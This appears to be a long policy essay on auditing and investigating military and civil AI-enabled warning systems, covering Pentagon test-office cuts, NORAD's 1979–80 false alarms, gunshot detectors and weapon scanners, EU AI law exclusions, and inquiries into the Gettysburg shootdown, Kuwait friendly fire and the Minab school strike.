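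Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the areas with "blockers" to eliminate, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks". The board could probably waive much of a self-audit, since the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets are set by a memo, not by statute. The strategy's passage on responsible AI covers ideological "tuning" and suppliers' restrictions on lawful military uses, and does not mention testing or monitoring.

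The under secretary for research and engineering runs the board and, since August 2025, has also supervised the AI office, which oversees responsible AI and previously reported to the deputy secretary. One official therefore has to both protect the checks and remove whatever slows fielding. If the board waives a test, the safety case should at least record who approved the waiver, which hazard it leaves untested, and when it expires.

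Speed also has benefits for safety. Newer models often make fewer errors, and a command that learns of a fault needs to correct it quickly. Hegseth wants feedback from operators within days and a single accountable leader for each of seven leading projects. Both would have helped before Dhahran. The strategy also calls for the latest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release, which affects an intelligence analyst's chatbot more than a purpose-built missile classifier.

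A 30-day deadline makes good logs more important. If the squadron ran an old and a new classifier side by side for 30 days, it would record about 200 harmless events, and a run without false alarms would show only that the new version's false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 70. Replaying ten years of stored data would be a much stronger test and could be done in the same month. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a large file of past intelligence questions with answers that analysts have since verified.

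The strategy's measures of success could discourage units from reporting problems. Hegseth ordered officials to track how fast projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on usage and mission impact. The public text contains no measure of false alarms, near misses or withdrawn tools. A unit that suspended a faulty tool would lower its usage figures and might lose funding as a result. Also measuring how many faults a unit finds and fixes would reduce that penalty, though units could then inflate the count with trivial faults.

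On 21 September 2026, three days after CNN published its story about the Chinese ship, three senators wrote that "recent events" had increased their concern that agencies were putting AI adoption ahead of governance. GAO argues that the two need not conflict, because crews will adopt AI faster if they can trust it. This argument is persuasive for testing and training, but less so for withdrawal conditions, which exist to stop people using a system they may still want. A command that accepts self-audit only because it speeds adoption will have little reason to enforce those conditions.

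## Audit by outsiders when the system is secret

Even a diligent command can miss the same faults as its contractor, or find a fault and lack the power to fix it. A third-party audit is done by people who neither build nor run the system and do not answer to those who do. Secrecy makes such auditors hard to find, because anyone checking a missile classifier needs a security clearance, a legal right to the data and enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad answer. Most people who have all three depend on the armed forces for jobs or contracts.

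### Who can look inside

In the United States, Congress can investigate a warning system directly or ask the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to do so. The Pentagon has an inspector general, and its Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. Military commands also hire outside experts with security clearances, and allies sometimes operate the same equipment.

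| Auditor | Independence | Access | Technical skill | Publication | Power to stop a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | High, though committees have interests of their own | Broad, but mostly through briefings | Low | Can print an unclassified version | Can refuse the money |
| GAO | High, since it works for Congress | Broad | Moderate | Routine, except for secret reports | None |
| Inspector general | Partial | Very broad | Moderate | Frequent | None, but can investigate fraud |
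| DOT&E | Partial, since the defence secretary controls its staffing | Broad for programmes on its list | High | Annual reports, restricted since July 2026 | Some, before full production |
| Cleared experts | Partial, since the customer pays | Whatever the contract allows | High | Rare | None |
| Allies | High, though they may depend on the system too | Whatever the partnership allows | Varies | Rare | Can decline to rely on it |

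By the strict definition, the inspector general and DOT&E are not third parties, because both work under the defence secretary. The secretary can block an inspector general's audit of sensitive operational plans or intelligence, but must explain the decision to Congress. The inspector general plans to review missile defence in fiscal 2027, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027*. None of the seven challenges listed there mentions AI.

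The power of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) comes from a law that keeps a major weapon out of full production until it has completed operational tests under a plan the office approved. The office therefore has much more influence over a new radar than over a classifier that a squadron already uses and a contractor updates every three months.

GAO can usually, but not always, publish what it finds. In September 2026 it issued a classified report on munitions shortages, and the public got only the title, number and date, as Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* noted. Earlier that year, for the first time in more than 20 years, defence officials blocked the release of GAO's annual report on the F-35 fighter by labelling it "Controlled Unclassified Information", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026).

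Allies are underrated as auditors. Israeli crews did the work of a good outside auditor in 1991 when they recorded the Patriot's drift before the Americans did. CNAS's *Time to Act* (2023) proposes testing military AI with adversaries as well, to reduce accidents that could lead to war. Rivals could sensibly compare test methods or agree on what counts as a failure, but sharing the classifier itself would show a rival how to hide a missile.

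### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. An internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", according to the memo quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. In an August 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, were still asking for the analysis behind the order (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

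Estimates of the cut vary because sources use different starting figures. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Warren and Norcross, citing the same audit, start from 126 posts, and Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) starts from 94 employees. The office therefore lost roughly two thirds to three quarters of its civilians, then regained some. In the area that covers space and strategic systems, which probably includes missile warning, GAO counted 14 posts before the order, 3 just after it and 9 in January.

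The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Several of the programmes that left the list are for missile warning. An earlier letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) names Enterprise Space-Based Missile Warning, a network of small satellites, part of the SBIRS programme, and the Upgraded Early Warning Radar.

A programme can leave DOT&E's oversight list for harmless reasons. *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Military Times, 2026) reports that GAO found some had finished testing and others had merged or ended. In other cases DOT&E decided that oversight was no longer necessary, and only those removals are cause for concern. The two lawmakers asked for the reason in each case. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department does not comment on letters from Congress, according to *Lawmakers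 press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (Breaking Defense, 2025).

The cuts also reduced DOT&E's access to test data and secure rooms, which an auditor of secret systems cannot work without. DOT&E's technical support came from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that also kept the Pentagon's raw test data. CBS News' *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office* reported that the institute received a notice ending all its tasks for the office. GAO found that DOT&E's staff then had trouble getting the data for about two months and also lost some of their secure rooms for working on classified programmes.

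Some systems may never reach DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. In February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for buying weapons. Its staff told GAO that the military services might use this route to avoid operational tests.

None of this shows that a faulty system has reached the forces. Military Times points out that GAO found a risk rather than an actual case, and much of the evidence comes from DOT&E staff, who had reason to object to losing colleagues. The services still test their own equipment. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. For a warning system, the two are hard to separate, because its worst errors may never show up in ordinary use and a second opinion is one of the few chances to find them beforehand.

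Congress has pushed back a little by requiring the Pentagon, in the defence act for fiscal 2026, to request enough money for DOT&E to do its legal duties. Bill Sponsor lists a section on the office's deputy directors in the House version of the next act, but Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported that the two chambers were still negotiating the final text in the autumn. Meanwhile, on 30 July 2026, DOT&E put 25 years of its unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires military credentials.

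### NORAD and its auditors, 1978 to 1985

GAO warned about NORAD's computers more than a year before test data appeared on NORAD's live screens. Its 1978 report on the 427M system, the upgrade that would process missile warnings, found two main problems, which GAO summarised again in 1981. First, management was divided, with at least eight contractors and four Air Force contract offices sharing the work and only one of those offices at NORAD. Second, the Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had insisted on a standard computer model that was not designed for live data, and NORAD had put off 49 missile-warning requirements because the machines lacked capacity. NORAD's programmers were spending nearly $3 million a year, about a quarter of their software resources, on making the standard software keep up.

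GAO recommended exempting NORAD from having to use the standard computers, designing a replacement, and improving a faulty power supply. The Air Force took no effective action and accepted the deficient system in September 1979, according to GAO's *Missile System Review* (1981).

Many insiders also saw the problems, but they had been no more able than outsiders to make the Air Force change its approach. NORAD's commander had asked three times for the programme's managers to move to Colorado. In 1977 an Air Force review group recommended a single contracting manager, but the office that ran the contracts rejected the proposal.

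GAO had warned about slow computers and muddled contracts, but it did not trace the false alarms that followed to either problem, so they did not quite prove it right. There may be an indirect link, because the standard software was taking up part of the budget of a command that could not get money for a separate test machine, but nobody has shown one.

The Senate Armed Services Committee acted quickly after the false alarms of June 1980. On 20 June, its chairman asked Hart and Goldwater to investigate, and they reported on 9 October. Hart visited the command posts at the Pentagon and NORAD, while committee staff went to SAC and interviewed officials. They saw enough to publish a detailed account of how the warning system worked and how often its operators held conference calls. But they relied heavily on briefings from the commands that had raised the false alarms.

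The senators were most troubled that no single commander was in charge. SAC managed the warning sensors, a communications command managed the electronics, another command developed new equipment, and NORAD's American component managed only the command post. The senators recommended putting all of this under one commander. They also wanted to exempt warning computers from the government's ordinary purchasing rules, which they thought guaranteed that equipment would be out of date.

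That second recommendation annoyed the House. The main purchasing law was known as the Brooks Act, after Representative Jack Brooks, who asked GAO in December 1980 to investigate the allegation that the buying process had contributed to the failures. GAO answered five months later that it had not. Buying the 427M equipment had taken 34 months, which was normal, but getting it to work was on course to take another 121 months, compared with about 30 for a typical system. GAO therefore advised against the broader exemption for now, so the two chambers received opposite advice.

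GAO had the better evidence on this point, because the delay came after the purchase. But although GAO was independent of the military, it was working for Brooks, who had an obvious stake in the answer. At his request, it did not seek official comments from the Pentagon. GAO also had little time, so it worked mainly at NORAD's headquarters and drew on its three earlier reviews.

The Air Force's own inspector general was as harsh as any outsider in a September 1980 report. The inspector general judged two of nine programmes for buying sensors and equipping command centres to be failures, including the 427M, which was $80 million to $100 million over budget.

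An Air Force team checked more than 3,000 wires and corrected wiring errors, and an outside firm helped design the stronger message check. Ford Aerospace, which identified the faulty chip, was less independent. It had helped write the software for the communications segment, according to GAO's list of contractors. Ford may well have been right about the chip, but it had a reason to prefer a hardware explanation.

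GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), a summary of testimony to Congress, shows how much had changed by September of that year.

| Measure | Who wanted it | Position in September 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems | NORAD and its engineers | In place |
| An end to false reports | Everyone | NORAD had addressed known causes, but false reports continued |
| Uninterruptible power supply | GAO, from 1978 | Due in November 1985 |
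| Modern replacement computers | GAO, from 1978 | Not before 1992, though NORAD had planned them for 1988 |
| Quarterly progress reports | Congress | GAO found no evidence that anyone was submitting them |

The Air Force also created a Space Command in 1982, which took over the warning sensors from SAC. This was close to what the senators had wanted, though others had asked for it too.

Within about a year, NORAD fixed the faults that had embarrassed it, but it took seven years to fix the power supply, which had not yet caused a famous false alarm. GAO's website now marks all four of its 1981 recommendations as closed but does not show whether anyone carried them out.

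### Gunshot detectors and weapon scanners

Civil alarms are easier for outsiders to check than military ones. Alarm companies keep their software secret, but police officers record what they find when they respond, and a city auditor can read those records.

ShotSpotter, sold by SoundThinking, uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts. Software picks out sounds that could be gunfire, and a company employee listens to the recording before the police get an alert. Chicago's Office of Inspector General (2021), in *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology*, counted 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021, or about 97 a day. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime for 4,556 of these alerts, or 9.1 percent. The figure is 10.9 percent if alerts with no recorded outcome are excluded.

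The company replied that its system was 97 percent accurate across all its customers. It also argued, fairly, that officers can find nothing even when someone has fired a gun, since people pick up cartridge cases and revolvers don't eject them. But the 97 percent figure depends on customers reporting mistakes, and an officer who finds an empty street usually can't tell whether the system made one.

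In June 2024 New York City's comptroller published an audit of eight sample months, in which police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of alerts as shootings. In one of those months, June 2023, officers responded to 940 alerts, confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 to be unfounded and could not determine whether the other 771 were shootings.

| How to count the 771 unsettled alerts | Share of alerts that were right |
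|---|---|
| All wrong | 13% |
| Left out | 72% |
| All right | 95% |

The auditors' criticism rests on the first row and the company's claim resembles the last, but neither measures accuracy. Testers could estimate accuracy better by firing guns at places and times the company doesn't know, and by having independent listeners judge a random sample of recordings. The low confirmation rate still matters to a police chief, because officers spend time on every alert whether or not there was a shot.

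Chicago switched ShotSpotter off in September 2024, three years after its inspector general's report. In New York, the comptroller advised the police not to renew their contract without a thorough evaluation. The police defended the system as a way to reach victims nobody had reported, and renewed the contract for three years in December 2024.

Evolv sells walk-through scanners that use sensors and AI to tell weapons from everyday objects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, brought a case against the company in November 2024 over its claims that the scanners detected weapons while ignoring harmless items. According to the complaint, a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that a student later used in a stabbing. Staff then raised the sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50 percent. The school faced the same trade-off between missed threats and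 false alarms as the satellite operators of 1980, and no setting could make the scanner perform as Evolv advertised.

Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing. It said the case concerned past marketing, not whether the scanners worked. Evolv paid no fine and can still sell the scanners, but the settlement barred it from making unsupported claims about detection and false alarms, and let some schools cancel their contracts.

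The FTC had examined Evolv's claims without measuring how well the scanners worked. The New York police, a customer, produced better evidence when they tried the scanners at 20 subway stations in the summer of 2024. They reported 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns. False alarms occurred in only 4 percent of scans but made up 91 percent of all alarms, because so few passengers carried a weapon. The police published no figure for weapons the scanners missed.

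An auditor with a security clearance could make the same calculations for missile warning. The data would be better, because it is nearly always clear within half an hour whether a missile alarm was real, whereas nobody may ever know whether a bang in Chicago was a gunshot.

### Why AI laws leave military systems out

The EU AI Act (2024), the most ambitious general law on AI, does not cover military warning systems because it excludes systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company, so a contractor that builds a missile classifier is also exempt.

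Whether the Act applies depends on how the technology is used. If a police force borrowed the army's software to watch a railway station, the Act would apply to that use. A company that sells one product to both armies and police must meet the Act's requirements for the civil version.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention excludes national defence from its scope. States also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. An intelligence agency's warning software might therefore face some legal limits, though not the convention's specific duties.

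These exclusions rest on legal arguments as well as military lobbying. EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and according to the Act's preamble, public international law is the better framework for military AI. The second argument is stronger for weapons than for warning systems, because the laws of war govern whom an army may attack and how, but barely address how often a radar classifier may raise a false alarm or who should check it.

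Even without the exemption, the AI Act would require few outside audits, because it lets companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. It requires independent checks mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need them under other laws. A parliament that wants outsiders to examine its army's warning software would have to pass a separate law with rules on clearances and secret evidence, which the Act lacks.

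### Cleared auditors and fixed limits

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that military AI has escaped the kind of safety limits that societies set for nuclear power. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis and thought that in a democracy, technical experts should calculate the risks and elected institutions should decide which ones to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now do both. Companies keep secret how a model was made and militaries keep secret how they use it, so an outside auditor would need access to both kinds of information.

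They want limits that stay fixed whatever a rival is doing, such as the levels engineers use for safety equipment. The strictest level allows a device to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. This limit is clear, but no one could prove from experience that a missile warning system meets it, because the system is needed only during an attack and would have to detect about 30,000 attacks without a miss. A limit on false alarms is more practical, since auditors can test it on stored data.

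A legislature could start by setting the highest acceptable rate of false alarms that reach the president, and leave less serious alarms to the general. Publishing this limit would reveal very little. Hart and Goldwater published how many conferences the command posts had held, and a rival would need to know far more than that to get a missile past the sensors.

Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. This seems too strict where AI would replace people who already make deadly mistakes. A fixed limit could keep an AI model out of an air-defence centre while leaving in place a crew that misidentifies aircraft more often. It would be better to apply the same limit to the crew and the model, and to test both on the same cases.

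Outside audit creates a security risk because every new person with access could leak. An auditor's file on a classifier would list the conditions in which it fails, which an enemy would want to know. The Pentagon made a related argument when it restricted DOT&E's annual reports, saying that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into a picture of American weaknesses. That is a reason to withhold reports from the public, but it doesn't rule out review by a few cleared people. If they work in the command's secure rooms and leave the file there, they add little to the risk from the contractor's staff, who already know the same weaknesses. Auditors therefore need secure rooms to work in, and DOT&E has been losing them.

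Outside audits also take time. Military Times reported that Hegseth told an audience in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade makes sense when the risk is wasted money, but less sense for warning software, because a fault missed during acquisition becomes an operational risk as soon as the squadron switches the software on.

A full outside audit of every update would be impractical. If an audit took two months and the contractor delivered a new classifier every three, each version would wait for approval for two of the three months before the next one arrived. Auditors could instead keep a set of stored events that the contractor has never seen, and run each new version on it in a day or two. They would tell the contractor only whether the version passed, since detailed results would help the contractor tune the model to the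 test. They would do a full audit only when the sensors, the type of model or the permitted use changed.

The auditors would also need more power than GAO had in 1978. The general's acceptance of the system could lapse unless the auditors renewed it. The defence secretary could overrule them in an emergency, but only in writing and with a copy to the congressional committees. Under that rule, someone would have had to sign a statement in September 1979 that the Air Force was accepting NORAD's computers against GAO's advice.

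## Investigating a malfunction

Unlike auditors, who look for faults before they cause harm, investigators start after something has gone wrong. In a warning system, the evidence can disappear within hours. Computers overwrite old sensor data, crews go off shift and compare accounts, and engineers change the software to get the system running again.

### How an inquiry proceeds

Suppose the imagined squadron's classifier reports a missile that does not exist. Someone outside the crew should first secure the squadron's logs, its recordings and an exact copy of the model. A digital fingerprint of the model file lets investigators show later that they tested the right version. The squadron must keep watching the sky, so it switches to its fallback while the investigators work on the copy.

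Investigators then reconstruct what each person saw and heard, minute by minute. Interviewing people separately and early helps, because memories drift towards what colleagues say. Investigators also need to reconcile clocks, since accounts of NORAD's false alarm on 6 June 1980 differ by 11 minutes on when it began. A normal display can be as informative as one that showed an attack. NORAD's own display looked normal that month, which suggested that the false data arose after its computers had analysed the sensor readings.

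Investigators next try to reproduce the fault on equipment that cannot send out an alarm. If they succeed, engineers can use the same test to check the repair.

Investigators also have to separate the trigger from the conditions that let its effects spread. One way is to imagine the event without each factor in turn, and then with a different trigger. In June 1980 the trigger was probably the faulty chip, and the main condition was the format of the line-check messages. Conditions like this usually result from decisions by people more senior than the crew, so an inquiry limited to the trigger tends to examine only junior staff.

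Finally, investigators publish what they can. They can usually describe the sequence of events, the kind of fault and the repair without revealing a radar's range or how to fool the model.

### NORAD's review board

In November 1979, test data appeared on NORAD's live screens, and the inquiry into it followed much of this procedure. An Air Force regulation already provided for an Operations Review Board to examine such events. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), compared the board to an aircraft accident board in a letter sending its report to the Air Force chief of staff. The board's testing and analysis took about four months. Hartinger's staff briefed Pentagon officials in January 1980, but NORAD held back the report until a final test on 14 February.

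The board never got the suspect device, the Message Generator Recorder, to repeat the failure, but Hartinger assured the chief of staff that new safeguards would prevent it from happening again.

That was a reasonable claim about test data, because the planned test centre would keep such data off live screens regardless of how they had reached them in November. But a test centre could not stop false data from other sources, and the faulty chip set off its alarms less than four months after the board's last test. SAC started checking NORAD's warnings against direct sensor data before alerting its crews only after those alarms. Either the November inquiry did not recommend such a rule or nobody acted on the recommendation.

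### Protected testimony and its price

After a serious aircraft accident, the US Air Force commonly runs two inquiries. A safety board investigates to prevent future accidents. It can promise witnesses confidentiality, and the Air Force may not use their protected statements to discipline them. A separate accident board uses the same physical evidence but takes its own witness statements without promising confidentiality, and writes a report for families, courts and the public.

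American courts have accepted this arrangement. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), a federal appeals court let the Air Force withhold statements it had obtained by promising confidentiality, but not mechanics' factual findings that could be separated from those statements. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the public could not get statements of this kind through a freedom-of-information request either.

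The argument for protecting witness statements is that witnesses will admit more. A duty officer who dismissed a radar reading because of exhaustion is much more likely to tell investigators if the admission won't end their career. But outsiders then cannot check the board's conclusions against what witnesses told it. A commander may also learn of negligence from a statement and be unable to use it.

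Disciplinary and criminal inquiries can punish people and clear those wrongly blamed, and the accused can challenge the evidence. But people speak less candidly in them, because suspects have a right to stay silent and their lawyers will often advise them to. These inquiries also tend to focus on whether someone broke a rule, so they may not examine whether the rule was bad or a screen was misleading.

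An Army inquiry into a missed warning in 2026 shows how hard it is for an inquiry to satisfy people if it does not look for fault. On 1 March an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by The Straits Times, the soldiers had been in bunkers since 7 a.m. A loudspeaker announced the all-clear at about 9:38, and the drone hit some 20 minutes later. Radar had not detected the drone, and no alarm sounded.

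An unnamed official quoted in WSOC-TV's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* said the Army investigated to establish facts and circumstances. The official said that looking for wrongdoing would have required a different kind of investigation, but that the Army would have reconsidered if it had found evidence of malfeasance. The investigation report recommended no discipline and concluded that the Army had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, though some soldiers' sworn statements in the report contradict that conclusion.

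CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* reports that relatives left Army briefings frustrated by what they considered a lack of accountability. A wounded officer has asked Congress for an independent investigation. The relatives could at least compare the conclusion with the statements, because the Army gave them a heavily redacted copy. If the Army had protected the testimony as an Air Force safety board would, they might never have learned of the conflict.

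For AI systems, a sensible compromise is to give both kinds of inquiry the logs, the model and the test results, and to protect only what witnesses say. With good logs, investigators depend less on memory. But logs don't record why a general accepted a classifier with known faults, so both inquiries should also see the signed acceptance.

### What AI changes

An investigator who has the right version of a classifier and its input can usually reproduce its mistake. A chatbot's mistakes are harder to reproduce because chatbots normally choose each piece of text partly at random. Turning off the randomness does not always solve the problem, because small rounding differences can still change a word, and every later word depends on it. These differences can occur between computers, or on one computer as its workload changes.

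One failed attempt to reproduce a chatbot's error means little. If a model makes a particular mistake in a share q of its runs, the chance that the mistake appears in none of n runs is (1 − q)^n. For a mistake that occurs in 2 percent of runs, 50 attempts would miss it about 36 percent of the time. Investigators would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

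When investigators see the mistake, they can look for its cause by changing one thing at a time, such as removing a document the chatbot had retrieved, and counting how often the mistake recurs. Asking the chatbot why it made the mistake is much less useful. It will give a plausible explanation, but that explanation is new text and may have little to do with how it produced the original answer.

All of this requires access to the version that failed. If the contractor delivers a new classifier every three months, it would replace the failed version before an inquiry as long as NORAD's had finished. A commercial supplier may withdraw an old chatbot, and may also hold the only record of what the user typed and which documents the model read. That would matter in the case of the Chinese ship if the chatbot was commercial.

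The buyer's contract has to require the supplier to keep every version of the system that has been in service and, after an incident, to preserve its records unchanged and hand them to investigators. Investigators will need the supplier's engineers to interpret the records, but those engineers have a reason to prefer explanations that blame the user, so the investigators should run the decisive tests themselves.

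### The *Gettysburg* inquiry

The cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two US Navy jets over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024, hitting one and narrowly missing the other. Both crew members of the first jet ejected and survived. A rear admiral from a different carrier strike group oversaw the inquiry, and the Navy released a redacted version of the 152-page report almost a year later. The ship's Aegis combat system is highly automated, but no published account of the report attributes the mistake to a machine-learning model.

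The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that people did not speak up strongly enough. It does not mention faulty equipment in the *Gettysburg* case, but the full report does, as TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Air Force Times (2025) explain. The Washington Times (2025) adds that new operators had just taken over the screens at a shift change.

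| Area | What investigators found | Account |
|---|---|---|
| Identification system | It failed intermittently and showed stale data | TWZ |
| Data link sharing aircraft positions | It was down for about three hours that evening | Air Force Times |
| Radar | The ship had reduced its coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead had problems | TWZ |
| Handover | The new operators did not know about the identification fault | The Washington Times |
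| Joint training | The cruiser had spent 7 of the previous 45 days with the strike group | TWZ |
| Planning | The cruiser took no part in planning that day's strikes | TWZ |
| What the crew believed | All friendly aircraft had already landed | Air Force Times |

The immediate cause was that the crew mistook two returning jets for enemy missiles. The table lists conditions that made this error easy to make and hard to correct. The crew thought its identification system worked, so it had less reason to treat an "unknown" contact cautiously than if it had known the system was broken. The strike group's lawyer was one of the first on its staff to notice the mistake, after seeing friendly markings on what others had called a missile.

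Investigators placed most of the blame on the captain. They called the decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025), and judged it wrong given all the information available to the ship. They also faulted people throughout the chain of command and said that action at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted responsibility in terms that were unusually specific for a senior officer, writing that he had failed to assess the combined risk from unreliable equipment and an unpractised force.

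The Navy's repairs support this wider reading. Officials told reporters that the identification fault affected ships across the fleet, and that they had spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting Aegis deficiencies and had begun 15 training initiatives. They praised the contractors for fixing the software quickly, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether any contractor was held accountable for the faults.

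It is also unclear what happened to those the Navy held responsible, because their names and any punishments are withheld from the public version. Air Force Times says the Navy relieved the captain in January 2025, which sounds like a sanction, but The Washington Times says this came after a standard two-year tour. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had taken action against everyone involved but did not feel "an obligation to publish those results to the world."

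That secrecy caused problems even before the report appeared. Air Force Times says investigators found that the aircrew had shared their accounts because they were upset at an apparent lack of accountability and saw nothing being done to prevent a repeat. A third party then posted the accounts on social media. A short interim notice explaining the identification fault to pilots and ships might have reassured the aircrew, and it would have been useful to every other crew in the Red Sea.

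### Still waiting for findings on Kuwait

Three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait on the night of 1 March 2026, Washington time. All six crew members survived. US Central Command's official statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that Kuwaiti air defences had shot the jets down by mistake and that the cause was under investigation. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in September or later, still cites only this March statement for the loss. No official account of the cause seems to have appeared since.

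Press reports disagree even about which weapon was used. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot shot down all three jets, a claim Janes calls uncorroborated. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported that a Patriot battery was generally thought to be responsible. Despite its title, the article contains no evidence that AI played any part.

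According to Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a Czech retelling of the Journal's report, investigators were checking whether the jets' identification signals worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes, and whether the two sides could talk to each other. These are the right questions, but answering them depends partly on Kuwaiti recordings and crews, and an American investigator can't order another country's pilot to give evidence. Allies who operate in the same airspace should agree beforehand to preserve records and hold joint inquiries.

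The Jerusalem Post's *US military investigates possible friendly fire incident downing F-16 fighter* reported in December 2026 that the US military was examining the loss of an F-16 near Oman. If the same identification problem contributed to this loss and the earlier one, nine months without a published finding would be hard to defend, though commanders may have warned crews privately.

### Minab, and what anyone has established about AI

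On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to about 175, most of them children. This was a targeting failure rather than a false alarm. The reported cause was that contrary evidence was held in a system that the main database did not read, and the same fault could produce a false intelligence warning.

There are few official American findings. In March Defense Secretary Hegseth announced an inquiry led by a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). But Central Command, which carried out the strike, had appointed the general, so the inquiry was only partly independent. Central Command's leader, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base, which made the case "more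 complex than the average strike" (Reuters, carried by Al-Monitor, 2026). According to its archived website, the school was next to a Revolutionary Guard compound, and satellite images show that walls separated the two by 2017.

The Pentagon had still not given the causes by 22 November, according to *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), an article on the Russian site 72news.ru that relays The Atlantic. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. It also said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target. The State Department rejected the report as not credible.

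Everything more specific comes from unnamed officials. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that an early Pentagon assessment found the United States at fault. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the fullest description of the later inquiry. Officials involved in that inquiry said that the target database still listed the site as a military facility. One analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 and logged remarks, apparently about those changes, in a system that was not connected to the database. It isn't clear whether the analyst wrote that the site had become a school.

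These officials said that staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System with its old military label, and that it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Maven had cut some of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Some staff expected it to flag outdated information, though nobody has explained why. Central Command had also reduced its civilian-protection team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported on 15 October that the unpublished findings list flawed intelligence, old imagery and overreliance on AI as causes. These reports probably rely on some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

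Palantir, which makes Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir reportedly added a feature to Maven that flags inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. The addition shows that such a check was possible, but not that the earlier version failed to work as intended.

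Nobody has officially established what part AI played. The wrong label was already in the database, and there is no public evidence that a model misidentified the school as a base. The more credible allegation is that people trusted AI-enabled software to catch old errors and checked less themselves. Testing that allegation would require the version of Maven in use on 28 February, its logs, the instructions and training that staff received, and a comparison with targets that people had prepared without Maven. The contract also matters because, according to two people familiar with it, the government kept primary responsibility for the data. Users can still form their own ideas of what a tool does.

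Even the most basic review may not have happened on time. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike, while Crust News describes the same report as saying that nobody ever ordered the review. The difference matters because a delayed review can still establish where the analyst's remarks went, if someone has preserved the records.

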